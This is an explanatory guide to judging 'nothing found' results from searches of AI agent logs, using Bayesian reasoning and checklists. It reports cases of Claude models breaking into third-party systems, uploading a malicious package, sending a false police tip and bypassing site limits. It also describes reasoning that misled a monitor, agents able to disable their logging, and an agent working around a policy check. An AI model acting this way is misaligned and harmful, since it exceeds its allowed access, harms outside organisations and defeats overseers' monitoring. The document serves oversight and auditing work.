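# When a search of AI logs finds nothing: how to judge and report a negative answer

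## What a "nothing found" answer can mean

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task largely by itself. It reads an instruction, then calls tools such as a command line, web browser or file editor, using the results to choose its next step. It sometimes repeats this cycle thousands of times. The software around it keeps a log of prompts, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs. Companies that run agents, and institutes that test them, depend on these logs to find out what the agents did. A transcript is the log of a single session.

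People can no longer read most AI logs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and handed work to sub-agents 79 times, and the run came to almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An overseer with thousands of transcripts instead questions them through a pipeline of filters, language models and summaries. Often the answer is a null result, meaning that the search found no instance of what the overseer asked about.

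Suppose a company wants to know whether any of its coding agents sent credentials, such as passwords or access keys, outside the company last month. The month's log holds 200,000 transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about seventeen years of full-time work to read them all. A search pipeline goes through the log overnight and reports "no suspicious activity found." The security team's confidence in that answer should depend on each step between the agents' actions and the report.

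### From the log to the answer

Pipelines differ in their parts, but they work in much the same order. They first record what the agents do as they run. Code wrapped around the agent logs each call to a model or a tool, and some systems also monitor from outside, at the network or at a gateway between the agents and external services. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the logs into inputs (the task, the available tools and any standing instructions), execution (the loop of model outputs, tool calls and results) and outputs (what the agent submits and any grading of it). Execution may include a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Kirgis and colleagues consider the trace especially valuable because it often shows intent before any action does.

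Next, somebody selects the transcripts to search by date, agent or type of task. If the log is large, a first-stage filter then narrows the set. The filter uses little compute to search by keyword, pattern or similarity of meaning, and a language model reads only the transcripts that pass the filter. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a search of this kind across roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. These were a little under 2% of the total, and no model read the rest.

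A model can take in only so much text at once, so the pipeline next splits long transcripts into spans, which are stretches with a marked start and end. A scanner then reads each span and produces a flag, a label or a short explanation. Here, "scanner" means a language model instructed to flag a stated behaviour, although *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word for plain keyword matching. A summarising step gathers the scanner's outputs into tables or prose, and a last step turns the summary into an answer.

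Each of these steps can introduce an error that carries into the next. Pilditch and colleagues, for instance, built a package that labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, and they point out that a sub-agent may have done something else. They also link every label to the transcript turns behind it, because model-written analysis is more text to check. Without such links, they warn, the tools risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

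### Five routes to the same sentence

The company's search may have found nothing because no agent sent a credential anywhere. But the pipeline can also report "nothing found" after a leak.

Even a good search will find nothing if the relevant record was never made or has since been lost. An agent may, for example, have sent a key by a route that the logging system did not record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent logs, found that existing systems commonly record individual model and tool calls but are less consistent in recording interactions between agents or across system boundaries. Fewer still keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Organisations can also be wrong about which logs they have. Brandy Wityak, who responds to incidents involving employees' unapproved use of AI tools, describes in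 Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026) how companies promise logs, then report three days later that they cannot find them or never stored them. Other logs expire, and firewall logs of outbound connections to AI platforms, often the clearest evidence of what left the organisation, tend to disappear first.

In other cases, the event is in the log but the search never reaches it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found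 a fourth incident among them, from January.

Routine data preparation can leave similar gaps. The worked example from Dubois and colleagues removes incomplete runs before the analysis begins. This makes sense for checking a test of an agent's skill, but in the credentials case it would discard a session that crashed just after the key had gone. A search of only the main agent's turns would miss far more. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens.

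A filter or scanner can also fail to flag a relevant passage that it checked. Dubois and colleagues searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals, cases where a model declined part of its task. The search found a few, but when they read transcripts themselves, they found clear refusals that contained none of the obvious keywords.

The reasoning recorded in a log can also mislead the language model searching it. Anthropic tested new monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, on the incidents it already knew about. The monitors would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it. The model had written repeatedly that it was working in a simulation, and its reasoning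 persuaded the monitor that no real harm was taking place.

Lastly, every stage of the search may work as intended while the event falls outside the question. Anthropic's September search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". In October the company disclosed a further group of unintended actions on live websites, which it considers much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one of them was a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and the company discovered on 28 September. The September statement can still be true, because the search was for more serious cases.

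A negative answer about containment also covers only what the search looked for. In August, Anthropic looked for escapes from its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no examples, among evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox tooling, of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. This is consistent with the three July incidents, which took place in a third party's environment where a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so the models did not have to break a boundary to reach it. Similarly, in the credentials example, a scanner told to flag passwords and access keys could miss a session cookie, a small file that can give its holder access to an account without a password.

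### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Failing to find something can be evidence that it is absent. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows under which conditions this is true. Other philosophers who treat evidence as a matter of probability have examined this reasoning, including Elliott Sober in work on missing fossils. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Carl Sagan applied to intelligent life on other planets and Donald Rumsfeld to weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, would make every null result worthless if taken literally.

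His argument starts from what makes something evidence. Bear tracks in the snow are evidence of a bear because tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has. It follows that bare snow is more likely if no bear has visited than if one has. Someone who looks and finds no tracks should therefore think a visit less probable than before. The slogan should be that a null result is evidence of absence to the extent that it is less likely if the behaviour occurred than if it did not.

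Stephens describes two situations in which seeing no bear tracks is not evidence that no bear came. In the first, nobody looks, so the chance of seeing tracks is about zero whether or not a bear came. In the second, a friend staying at the cabin always covers up tracks, so the snow is equally likely to be bare either way. An agent that can alter its own log could likewise remove the traces a search would look for.

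The slogan keeps some force as a warning. A null result does not prove absence as a matter of logic, and a clinical trial that finds no difference between a drug and a placebo may simply have had little chance of detecting one. Stephens is also explicit that his argument gives the direction in which belief should move and leaves the distance open. For that one needs numbers and Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates the probability of a claim before an observation to its probability afterwards:

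P(occurred | null) = P(null | occurred) × P(occurred) / P(null)

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator, P(null), is the total probability of a null result. It is the probability that the behaviour occurred and the search missed it, plus the probability that the behaviour did not occur and the search found nothing.

One simplification is reasonable here. Suppose that staff check every flag and dismiss the mistaken ones, so that no false alarm is left standing and an innocent month always ends in a null result. For rare and serious events this is often practicable. Kirgis and colleagues use the example of a coding agent deleting a database: there will be few real cases, people can sort true flags from false ones by hand, and the design of the search should therefore concentrate on avoiding misses. Write p for the probability, before the search, that the behaviour occurred, and d for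 the probability that the search would report it if it did. The rule becomes:

P(occurred | null) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the security team thought there was a 10% chance of a leak before it ran the search, and the search would report a leak 90% of the time if there was one. The chance that there is a leak and the search misses it is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The chance that there is no leak is 90%. The search finds nothing in both cases, so after a null result the chance of a leak is 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker searches and for a team that initially thought the chance of a leak was 50%.

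| Probability that the search reports a leak if there was one | Probability of a leak after a null result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 48.7% |

When a search that would catch one leak in twenty finds nothing, the team's estimate of the chance of a leak falls only from 10% to 9.5%. Yet the search gives the same "nothing found" answer as one that would catch nine in ten. The remaining doubt also depends on how likely a leak seemed beforehand. A team with good reason to suspect a leak is left with about as much doubt after the stronger search as an unworried team has after the nearly useless one.

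Colleagues who disagree about the initial odds of a leak can still agree on what the search contributed, because a null result multiplies any starting odds by 1 − d. With the strong search, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 90. False alarms weaken this effect because they make a clean result less likely in a month without a leak. If unresolved flags are equally likely with and without a leak, a null result doesn't change the odds. This rule gives the probability that the behaviour happened at all, but an upper bound on how often it may have happened requires a different calculation.

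### Recorded, then reported

The detection probability d is itself a product, because a search can report only what the log holds:

d = P(recorded, if it occurred) × P(reported, if recorded)

The probability of a report given a record is the pipeline's sensitivity, which is the probability that the whole pipeline, from selection to final answer, reports an instance that is in the stored log. An instance counts as missed whether the search never opened its transcript or a scanner read the passage and misjudged it. If every transcript is equally likely to contain the leak, the company's search includes half of them, and the later stages report 90% of the leaks in that half, the sensitivity is 45%.

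Using sensitivity alone as d can make a leak seem much less likely than it is. Suppose tests show a sensitivity of 95%, but there is only a 60% chance that the company's logging would have recorded a leak. Then d is 57%, and a null result lowers the team's estimated probability of a leak from 10% to 4.6%. Using 95% as d would give 0.6%, which is roughly eight times too low. Even a flawless search of the same log would leave the probability at 4.3%, so a better scanner would barely help, whereas raising the chance of a record to 90% would lower it to 1.6%.

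The product of the two probabilities doesn't account for the possibility that the question describes the wrong thing, because both probabilities refer to the behaviour as the question defines it. For example, a pipeline with 95% sensitivity for passwords and access keys may have almost none for session cookies. A null result from such a pipeline makes a leaked password much less probable but barely changes the probability of a leaked cookie.

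## Fixing the question and the set of transcripts to be searched

Before the search starts, the security team should write down five things: the behaviour it is looking for, how serious a case must be to count, the period, the systems, and the unit in which it will count cases. It has to decide, for example, whether a session cookie counts as a credential. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance, because anyone who has seen the results can find a definition that suits them. Similarly, a team that finds an expired password in an outgoing message can decide on the spot that expired passwords were never part of the question. The team may be right, but if it then reports that it found nothing, that deserves less trust than the same report from a team that ruled out expired passwords beforehand.

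For the credentials question, the written version might look like this:

| Decision | Loose version | Version fixed before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Leaked credentials | An agent sends a password, access key, session cookie or other secret that opens an account to an address outside the company's control |
| Severity threshold | Anything suspicious | The secret still worked when it left; reviewers record expired and test secrets separately |
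| Period | Last month | Every session with at least one action between the first and last minute of the month, including sessions that began earlier or crashed |
| Systems | Our coding agents | Every coding agent on company accounts or machines, including scheduled jobs, sub-agents and agents that contractors run |
| Unit | Cases | The session; a sub-agent's work belongs to the session that started it |

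The table defines the behaviour as an act that a reader can see in a transcript. The definition leaves out whether the agent meant to leak anything or broke an instruction, because reviewers can argue about intent and permission after the search finds the act. The severity threshold is the lowest level of harm that the team will count. The scanner should still look for cases below the threshold, so that the team can record them for later without reporting them now.

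Together these decisions define the population, which is every session the answer covers. The pipeline works from a list of transcripts that a person or a database query compiled, and that list may not match the population.

### How a short list narrows the answer

Search software usually reports an error if the scanner crashes halfway through a transcript, but not if the transcript never reached the scanner. In that case, the search finishes with a count of zero. The team then writes that no coding agent leaked a credential last month, and readers assume that the search covered every agent.

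Suppose the company selects transcripts by a tag that its deployment software attaches to coding agents, and 4,000 of the month's 200,000 sessions lack the tag. The search covers the other 98%. If a leak is equally likely in each session, and the pipeline reports 90% of the leaks in the transcripts it searches, the search has an 88% chance of reporting a leak that occurred. A null result then lowers the team's estimate of the probability of a leak from 10% to 1.3%.

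But sessions seldom lose their tags at random. The 4,000 untagged sessions may come from experimental agents that engineers started by hand, outside the normal deployment and its network restrictions. If those sessions account for half of the risk, the chance of reporting a leak that exists drops to 45%, and a null result leaves the estimated probability of a leak at 5.8%. The value of the result depends on how much of the risk the searched transcripts cover, and the proportion of transcripts searched can be a poor guide to that.

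### July: 141,006 runs and a missing set

Anthropic's 2026 reviews of its own models show this happening in practice.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases, in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been closed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it published on 30 July. In each, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access.

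The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of the same evaluation attacked the same company. Counted by run, the rate is about 1 in 23,500. Dividing incidents by total runs gives 1 in 47,000, which mixes two units and makes the problem look half as common. A count of victims would need its own rule, since Anthropic counts three affected organisations, although 15 outside systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package. A negative answer also needs a defined unit, because "no new incident" could be true in a month when an agent repeated a known attack in ten more runs.

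On 30 July, the evidence showed only that Anthropic's search had found three incidents among the 141,006 cybersecurity runs it had picked out as possibly online. It did not support a total for all of the company's evaluations. The figure 141,006 is only the number of runs reviewed, though its exactness gives an impression of completeness. The July post does not give the number of runs left out or the date of the earliest run reviewed. It dates the earliest incidents to April, which implied that the company knew of none before then.

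That date held until August, when the fourth incident came to light. In that run, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password on a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It had reached the internet by the same route as a model in one of the July incidents.

Anthropic says it used an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It is not entirely clear whether the agent never put the January run on the list or had the transcript and passed over it. Anthropic writes that the missing transcripts "also turned out to have internet access", which suggests that they were never on the list. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* likewise describes a separate batch that the initial review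 missed.

If the list was at fault, the likely problem was the rule for selecting runs. Anthropic selected runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents had happened because people were wrong about whether it could. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside partner whose evaluations these were, had known that the connection was open. A list based on people's beliefs about a system's configuration will tend to omit sessions that were misconfigured, which are the ones that matter most in a search for containment failures. It is safer to select sessions by facts that do not depend on the suspected fault, such as who ran them, when and on which system, and then look for signs of the fault in the transcripts.

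Routine monitoring did little to fill the gap. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

There is a case for the company's quick search of an incomplete list in July. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, four days after starting, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Completing the list first might have taken weeks, while the victims kept using compromised systems. The company also promised in its post to provide updates if details changed. Such a search can be the right first step if the people running it treat the answer as provisional and keep working on the list.

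### September: 481 million transcripts

For its next search, Anthropic relied much less on beliefs about which environments had internet access. It gathered roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations outside cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments (in which models practise tasks during training) and the logs of sub-agents. The first-stage filter then searched the transcripts' text for signs of internet access.

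The unit had also changed, from runs to transcripts. A run that hands work to sub-agents can produce several transcripts, so the 481 million transcripts do not each represent a separate task and cannot be compared directly with July's 141,006 runs.

For serious break-ins over the internet, the answer the company published on 9 September was much stronger evidence than the July answer. The list was far longer, and the pipeline found the four known incidents again, which showed that it could recognise such an attack. But the four were a narrow test, because they all came from cybersecurity exercises that the same partner had built.

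Anthropic wrote that the list included "many" evaluations outside cybersecurity, which is not all of them, and ended its description with "and more". A reader can't tell from this description whether the search covered a particular session.

The choice of systems also affected the count. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet while the institute was testing it. Anthropic said that its September assessment did not cover this incident and that it planned to examine those transcripts separately. So by 9 September the public knew of at least five incidents in which Claude models had acted without authorisation on the live internet, though Anthropic's figure of four was correct for the systems it had chosen to cover.

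The September answer is limited to cases "of similar or worse severity", which is the hardest part of it to define. The phrase compares other cases with the four known incidents, but the ranking of those incidents depends on what is measured. In July, Anthropic judged that the attack by Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact, because the model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of how the model had reasoned and how far it had gone to publish its package. A new case with slight damage but alarming reasoning could therefore be either included or excluded.

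A team can avoid this by writing a short scale before it searches, with an example at each level. In the credentials case, the lowest level might be a test key sent to an outside address, the middle level a working key that nobody used, and the highest level a working key that somebody outside the company used to open an account. The threshold in the table above is the middle level. Two reviewers who disagree about a case can then at least say which level they dispute.

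### October: the cases below the line

One month after the September answer, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

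Anthropic ranks these cases well below the earlier incidents, but some are closer to them in seriousness than that ranking may suggest. In one case that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, discovered a flaw there and ran commands on the server. Many security teams would call that a break-in, even though the model did it only to finish a calculation. The case would therefore count in a search for "unauthorised access" but not in one for harm comparable to a stolen customer database.

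The change in systems also explains why these cases came to light late. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese technology news report, describes a review that began in July with cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be offline. The review later widened to tests on live websites, the company's internal use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. The July question was about escapes from closed environments, so it would have excluded anything that happened in the live-website tests, where the model was supposed to be online, however well the search worked.

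The false tip to the Philadelphia police is the clearest example of how the severity clause limited the September answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip five days before the first review began. The tip was 53 days old when Anthropic published its September answer, and the police department says the company discovered it 19 days later. ITmedia reports that Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, after completing technical checks.

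The tip, which the police system marked as spam, did not make the September answer false on Anthropic's severity scale. But the answer would have been the same whether there were no lesser cases or hundreds, so it was not evidence that there were none. Readers also could not tell from it what had happened to the session with the tip. The session may have been missing from the list, which included only some of the evaluations outside cybersecurity. The first stage or Claude may have passed over it. Somebody could also have read it and judged it too minor to report, although the discovery date makes that unlikely.

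The police judged the severity differently. They said their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A threshold that suits an AI company studying its models may not suit the organisation that received the false information. Whoever sets the threshold should say whose losses it takes into account, and should record less severe cases that affect outsiders even if the main answer leaves them out.

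The tip also shows why the definition of the behaviour should describe an act. According to Search Engine Journal, the model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. A scanner looking for broken instructions could therefore have read the whole session and correctly flagged nothing. In another evaluation, the same model submitted a form despite instructions to stop before the final submission, and such a scanner should catch that. A scanner looking for any form sent to an outside organisation would have found both.

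The White House gave another negative answer after the October disclosure, saying Anthropic had told it that the activity had stopped and that nothing similar was going on. This answer rested partly on prevention, because Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If the cut-off works, new cases in evaluations are unlikely, and nobody needs to read a transcript to establish that. The cut-off does not cover ordinary internal use, where one of the cases arose when Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company also heavily restricted its web-fetching tool and built software to detect and block such behaviour. The negative answer for internal use depends on how well those measures work.

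### Making a second list

Anthropic found its missing transcripts because staff were putting together a set for somebody else. A team can look for such gaps deliberately by having a second person list the sessions from different records, without seeing the first list. If the first list comes from tags in the log, the second might come from the model provider's bills, the job scheduler or the network gateway. Irregular's records of its own evaluations would have been an obvious source for Anthropic's second list, because they would not have depended on which environments Anthropic believed to be online. The July post describes working with Irregular on the review but does not mention comparing lists of runs.

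Suppose the company tries this on one department. The tags identify 9,000 sessions and the bills identify 8,000, with 7,200 on both lists. The team can immediately look up the 800 sessions that appear only in the bills and check why each had no tag. If most of them are scheduled jobs that run at night, the team has found a class of sessions that the search would have missed.

The overlap also gives an estimate of what both lists lack. If the lists are independent, sessions from the bills are a fair test of the tags. The tags caught 7,200 of those 8,000, or 90%, so the 9,000 tagged sessions should be about 90% of the total:

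estimated total = (sessions on list A × sessions on list B) / sessions on both = (9,000 × 8,000) / 7,200 = 10,000

The two lists together contain 9,800 different sessions, so an estimated 200 are on neither. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations, and census offices use it to estimate how many people they missed.

The estimate is reliable only if the two lists miss sessions independently. An agent that an employee runs on a personal account will appear in neither the company's tags nor its bills, so it can't be detected from their overlap. If the same sessions tend to be missing from both lists, the estimate will be too low. It is better to pair records that miss sessions for different reasons, so network records would complement the tags better than a second query of the same log. An outside reviewer who chooses what to look at can also help. Anthropic signed an agreement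 that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, so METR does not have to accept the company's view of when the trouble began and ended.

### A checklist for the population

1. Write down the question, with the date and the names of those who agreed it, before anybody sees a result. Describe the behaviour as an act, and include one example that counts and one that narrowly does not.
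2. Set the severity threshold on a scale with examples, and decide who will keep the record of cases below it.
3. Give the period a first and last minute in a stated time zone, and say what places a session inside it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so the start and end of one session can easily fall in different months.
4. Go through the systems by who operates them: the company's own teams, contractors, testing partners and outside evaluators. Name any group whose transcripts the search will not include.
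5. Choose the unit, and decide how to count retries, repeated runs of one task and the work of sub-agents.
6. Select sessions by facts that do not depend on the suspected fault, and keep those that ended badly. The Mythos 5 run ended when the session timed out, and the January run when the model had used up its token budget. A rule that dropped unfinished runs could have removed two of the four incidents.
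7. Save the list itself, together with the query that produced it, the time of the query and the number of sessions. For every exclusion, note the reason and how many sessions it removed.
8. Have somebody else make a second list from different records, and account for every session that appears on only one of the two.
9. If an unlisted session turns up later, limit the earlier answer to the earlier list. Find out what else shares the reason for the omission, add those sessions, and search again.

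## Checking that the log could show the behaviour at all

Even a correct list of sessions may include some that left no record. The company in the credentials example had assumed that its log held 200,000 transcripts, because the model provider had billed it for 200,000 sessions that month. When the team matches the billing records to the log session by session, it finds only 196,000 transcripts. A better query might find sessions that merely lack a tag, but no query can search the other 4,000 sessions, 2% of the month's total, because they have no transcripts.

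The stored transcripts need checking too. A transcript can omit the step in which a key left the company, or include the step but omit the facts that would identify it as a leak.

### Sessions without a transcript

Transcripts usually go missing for ordinary reasons: the logging service was down, a new machine had no logging software, or a session crashed before uploading its record. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a system of signed records for agents' work and point out that any logger captures only the calls that reach it. Their rule is that "absence is not a pass", so a session that never reached the logger can't be counted as having passed.

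Bills and other records that can supply a second list of sessions also show which sessions left no transcript. The team should match session identifiers rather than compare totals, because duplicate transcripts can hide missing ones. A log with 5,000 missing sessions and 1,000 duplicate transcripts would appear to be only 4,000 short.

These records may also have gaps. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) describes a tool that followed four coding agents for 93 days and compared their transcripts with the records of a gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its calls to models. Developers often run Claude Code and Codex on a subscription, and much of that traffic bypasses the gateway. The trial covered only 51 sessions, too few to show how common the problem is, but a company that pays for some agents by subscription can't assume that its usage bill lists every session.

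The missing 2%, like the untagged sessions, may differ from the rest. If agents upload their transcripts when they finish, the log is most likely to lose sessions that crash or run out of time. If developers have to switch logging on, the log will over-represent people who follow the rules. *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a dataset of coding-agent sessions on GitHub, describes a similar bias in another dataset, SWE-chat. Developers had to install a logging tool and submit its records to take part, which skewed the sample towards sessions that turned out well. At the company, agents that engineers start by hand may lack logging software as well as tags, and an agent with enough access could switch off its own logging.

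The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that the team put the chance of a leak at 10% before the search, that there was at most one leak, and that a flawless search of the 196,000 transcripts found nothing.

| Chance of a leak in a missing session, compared with a stored one | Share of possible leaks that would leave no transcript | Probability of a leak after the search |
|---|---|---|
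| The same | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 times as high | 17% | 1.8% |
| 50 times as high | 51% | 5.3% |

The team can judge which row is closest from the accounts, start times and token counts on the bill. If most of the missing sessions fall within a six-hour failure of the logging service, they probably resemble the other sessions from those hours. If they cluster in one team's accounts or among the longest sessions, there is more reason to be suspicious and to search for copies. Claude Code and Codex keep transcripts in a folder on the machine where they run, so some of the missing sessions may still be there.

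### Gaps inside a transcript

Some logging systems drop events without a trace. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls and write its log, and kept a separate ledger of what passed between each harness and its model. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, this or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 transcripts. The researchers found 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses, and nearly all of the 33 were SWE-agent's. The rejected calls never ran, so they could not have leaked a key, but a team checking whether an agent had tried to send one could get the wrong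 answer.

Sequence numbers can expose lost events, since a transcript that jumps from event 41 to event 43 is missing one. This works only if the software assigns the numbers before the point at which events can be lost. If a harness numbers events as it saves them, the numbers will be consecutive even if some events were never saved. Events lost from the end of a transcript leave no gap in the numbering, but a closing entry with the total number of events can reveal the loss.

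A crash can also leave a call in the log without its result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent opening a support ticket. The log records the call and the ticket service creates the ticket, but the process running the agent crashes before recording the result. A reader might conclude that the call failed, although the ticket exists. The team should list every call without a result and check the receiving system to see what happened.

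Sub-agents often have their own logs, sometimes on other machines. Each call that hands work to a sub-agent should lead to a transcript that carries the parent session's identifier, so the team can count the calls whose transcripts are missing. This is harder in some log formats, such as the one Kainan and Hershman propose, where the field for the parent session is optional.

Other logs list every action but leave out the content. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. A log may meet a formal minimum and still have this gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft's minimum fields for agent logs include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those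 fields would be nearly useless for the credentials question. The team can test for this by drawing a few hundred outgoing calls at random and counting how many were logged with both a destination and a body.

Companies sometimes deliberately blank out passwords before storing a log, because a log full of working passwords is a security risk. Doing so also removes the evidence this search looks for. One compromise is to store a keyed fingerprint of each password, which is a code computed from the password and a separate key. Reviewers can then match an outgoing password to a known one without reading it.

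Some systems store only the first few thousand characters of a tool result, so the end of a long result may be missing from the log. Many results with exactly the same length are a sign of such a limit. To confirm it, an engineer can have an agent print a long text that ends in a known word, then look for that word in the stored transcript.

A leak may involve two agents. One reads a key and saves it in a shared file, and another, which never saw where the key came from, uploads the file. Neither transcript shows the whole leak. Pilditch and colleagues reconstructed exchanges through shared files in their long research run by linking each recorded access to earlier writes by other sessions. They found 922 such accesses across 131 sessions, and 346 of these accesses connected one sub-agent to another. Their method missed direct messages and some shell commands, so there were probably more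 exchanges. The same matching can also help find gaps in the log. If an agent read a new file that no logged session wrote, or received a message that no logged session sent, some records are probably missing.

The team can check for many of these gaps at once with a dummy key. An engineer has a test agent send the key to an outside address that the company controls, by every route the team can think of, such as an email, a shell command, a commit to a public repository, or a sub-agent. Someone then checks that the stored transcripts include each transmission, with its destination and content. If a transmission is absent or incomplete, a scanner would probably miss a real key sent by the same route.

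### Complete transcripts that lack the deciding facts

Even a transcript that contains every word and call may not show whether the behaviour occurred. The team defined a leak as a working secret sent to an address outside the company's control. A transcript may show an agent posting a key to a web address, but not who owned the address that day or whether the key had expired. Those facts are in the company's list of domains and its key-management system.

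Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study actions that look normal and follow the user's request but break a rule because of facts the agent cannot see. In one example, a user asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet is a staffing plan with pay guidance, and only managers and the HR department may read it. The assistant shares all three files, and someone reading the transcript later would see it following the user's request.

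Wu and Gong wrote 120 cases of this sort about office email and file sharing. In half of them, the agent would break a rule by doing what the user asked. The other half were similar but safe. The tools returned ordinary business data with no hint of the rules. Five models worked through all the cases, and human reviewers read the 600 traces (records of the models' replies and tool calls) and labelled 304 as violations.

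The researchers then ran two automatic checkers on the traces. One searched only the visible content for signs such as sums of money and words about pay. It caught 122 of the 304 violations, or 40%. The other, Sentinel, could also query a database of the hidden facts, such as who may read each document and which contacts are still active. Across 599 traces, it gave 5 false positives and missed 37 violations that the human reviewers had found, so it caught 88%.

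The test favours Sentinel because Wu and Gong wrote the cases, the database and the checker's rules themselves. The content checker was a simple pattern match, and they do not claim it matches commercial products. However, in ten of the 37 misses, Sentinel had returned a request for clarification instead of blocking the action. A person reviewing old logs could follow up those ten, which would leave at most 27 misses.

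A real company's database would have gaps, so Wu and Gong also deleted people and documents from theirs at random. Before the deletions, Sentinel caught every violation in the test set. With 90% of the entries left, it caught 87% on average, though individual trials ranged from 65% to 100% depending on which entries were deleted. With half left, it caught 52%. Removing only the labels that separate internal from external people and documents cut the figure to 40%. Better rules could not have caught the missed violations, because the database no longer held the facts needed to detect them.

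A log may also fail to show whether an action was permitted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent worked around the check. They also prove that if a log omits a field on which a rule depends, nobody can determine from that log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it records.

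Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of 90 studies. Whether a log is sufficient depends on the question, so a bigger log is not necessarily better. Later analysis also cannot faithfully recover evidence the system never recorded. They suggest removing one type of record at a time to see which ones an analysis needs. The credentials team could do this on a small scale by hiding the network records from a reviewer and asking which known cases the reviewer can still decide.

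### Comparing the agent's account with a separate record

Recording the agent's actions from outside as well can reveal many of these gaps. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a design called the Agent Execution Record. The agent records its intentions, tool calls and conclusions at each step, while three interceptors keep separate records. One copies every request to a tool server and every response, another records each shell command before it runs, and the third monitors the agent's working folders for file changes. The agent can read the interceptors' records but cannot alter them.

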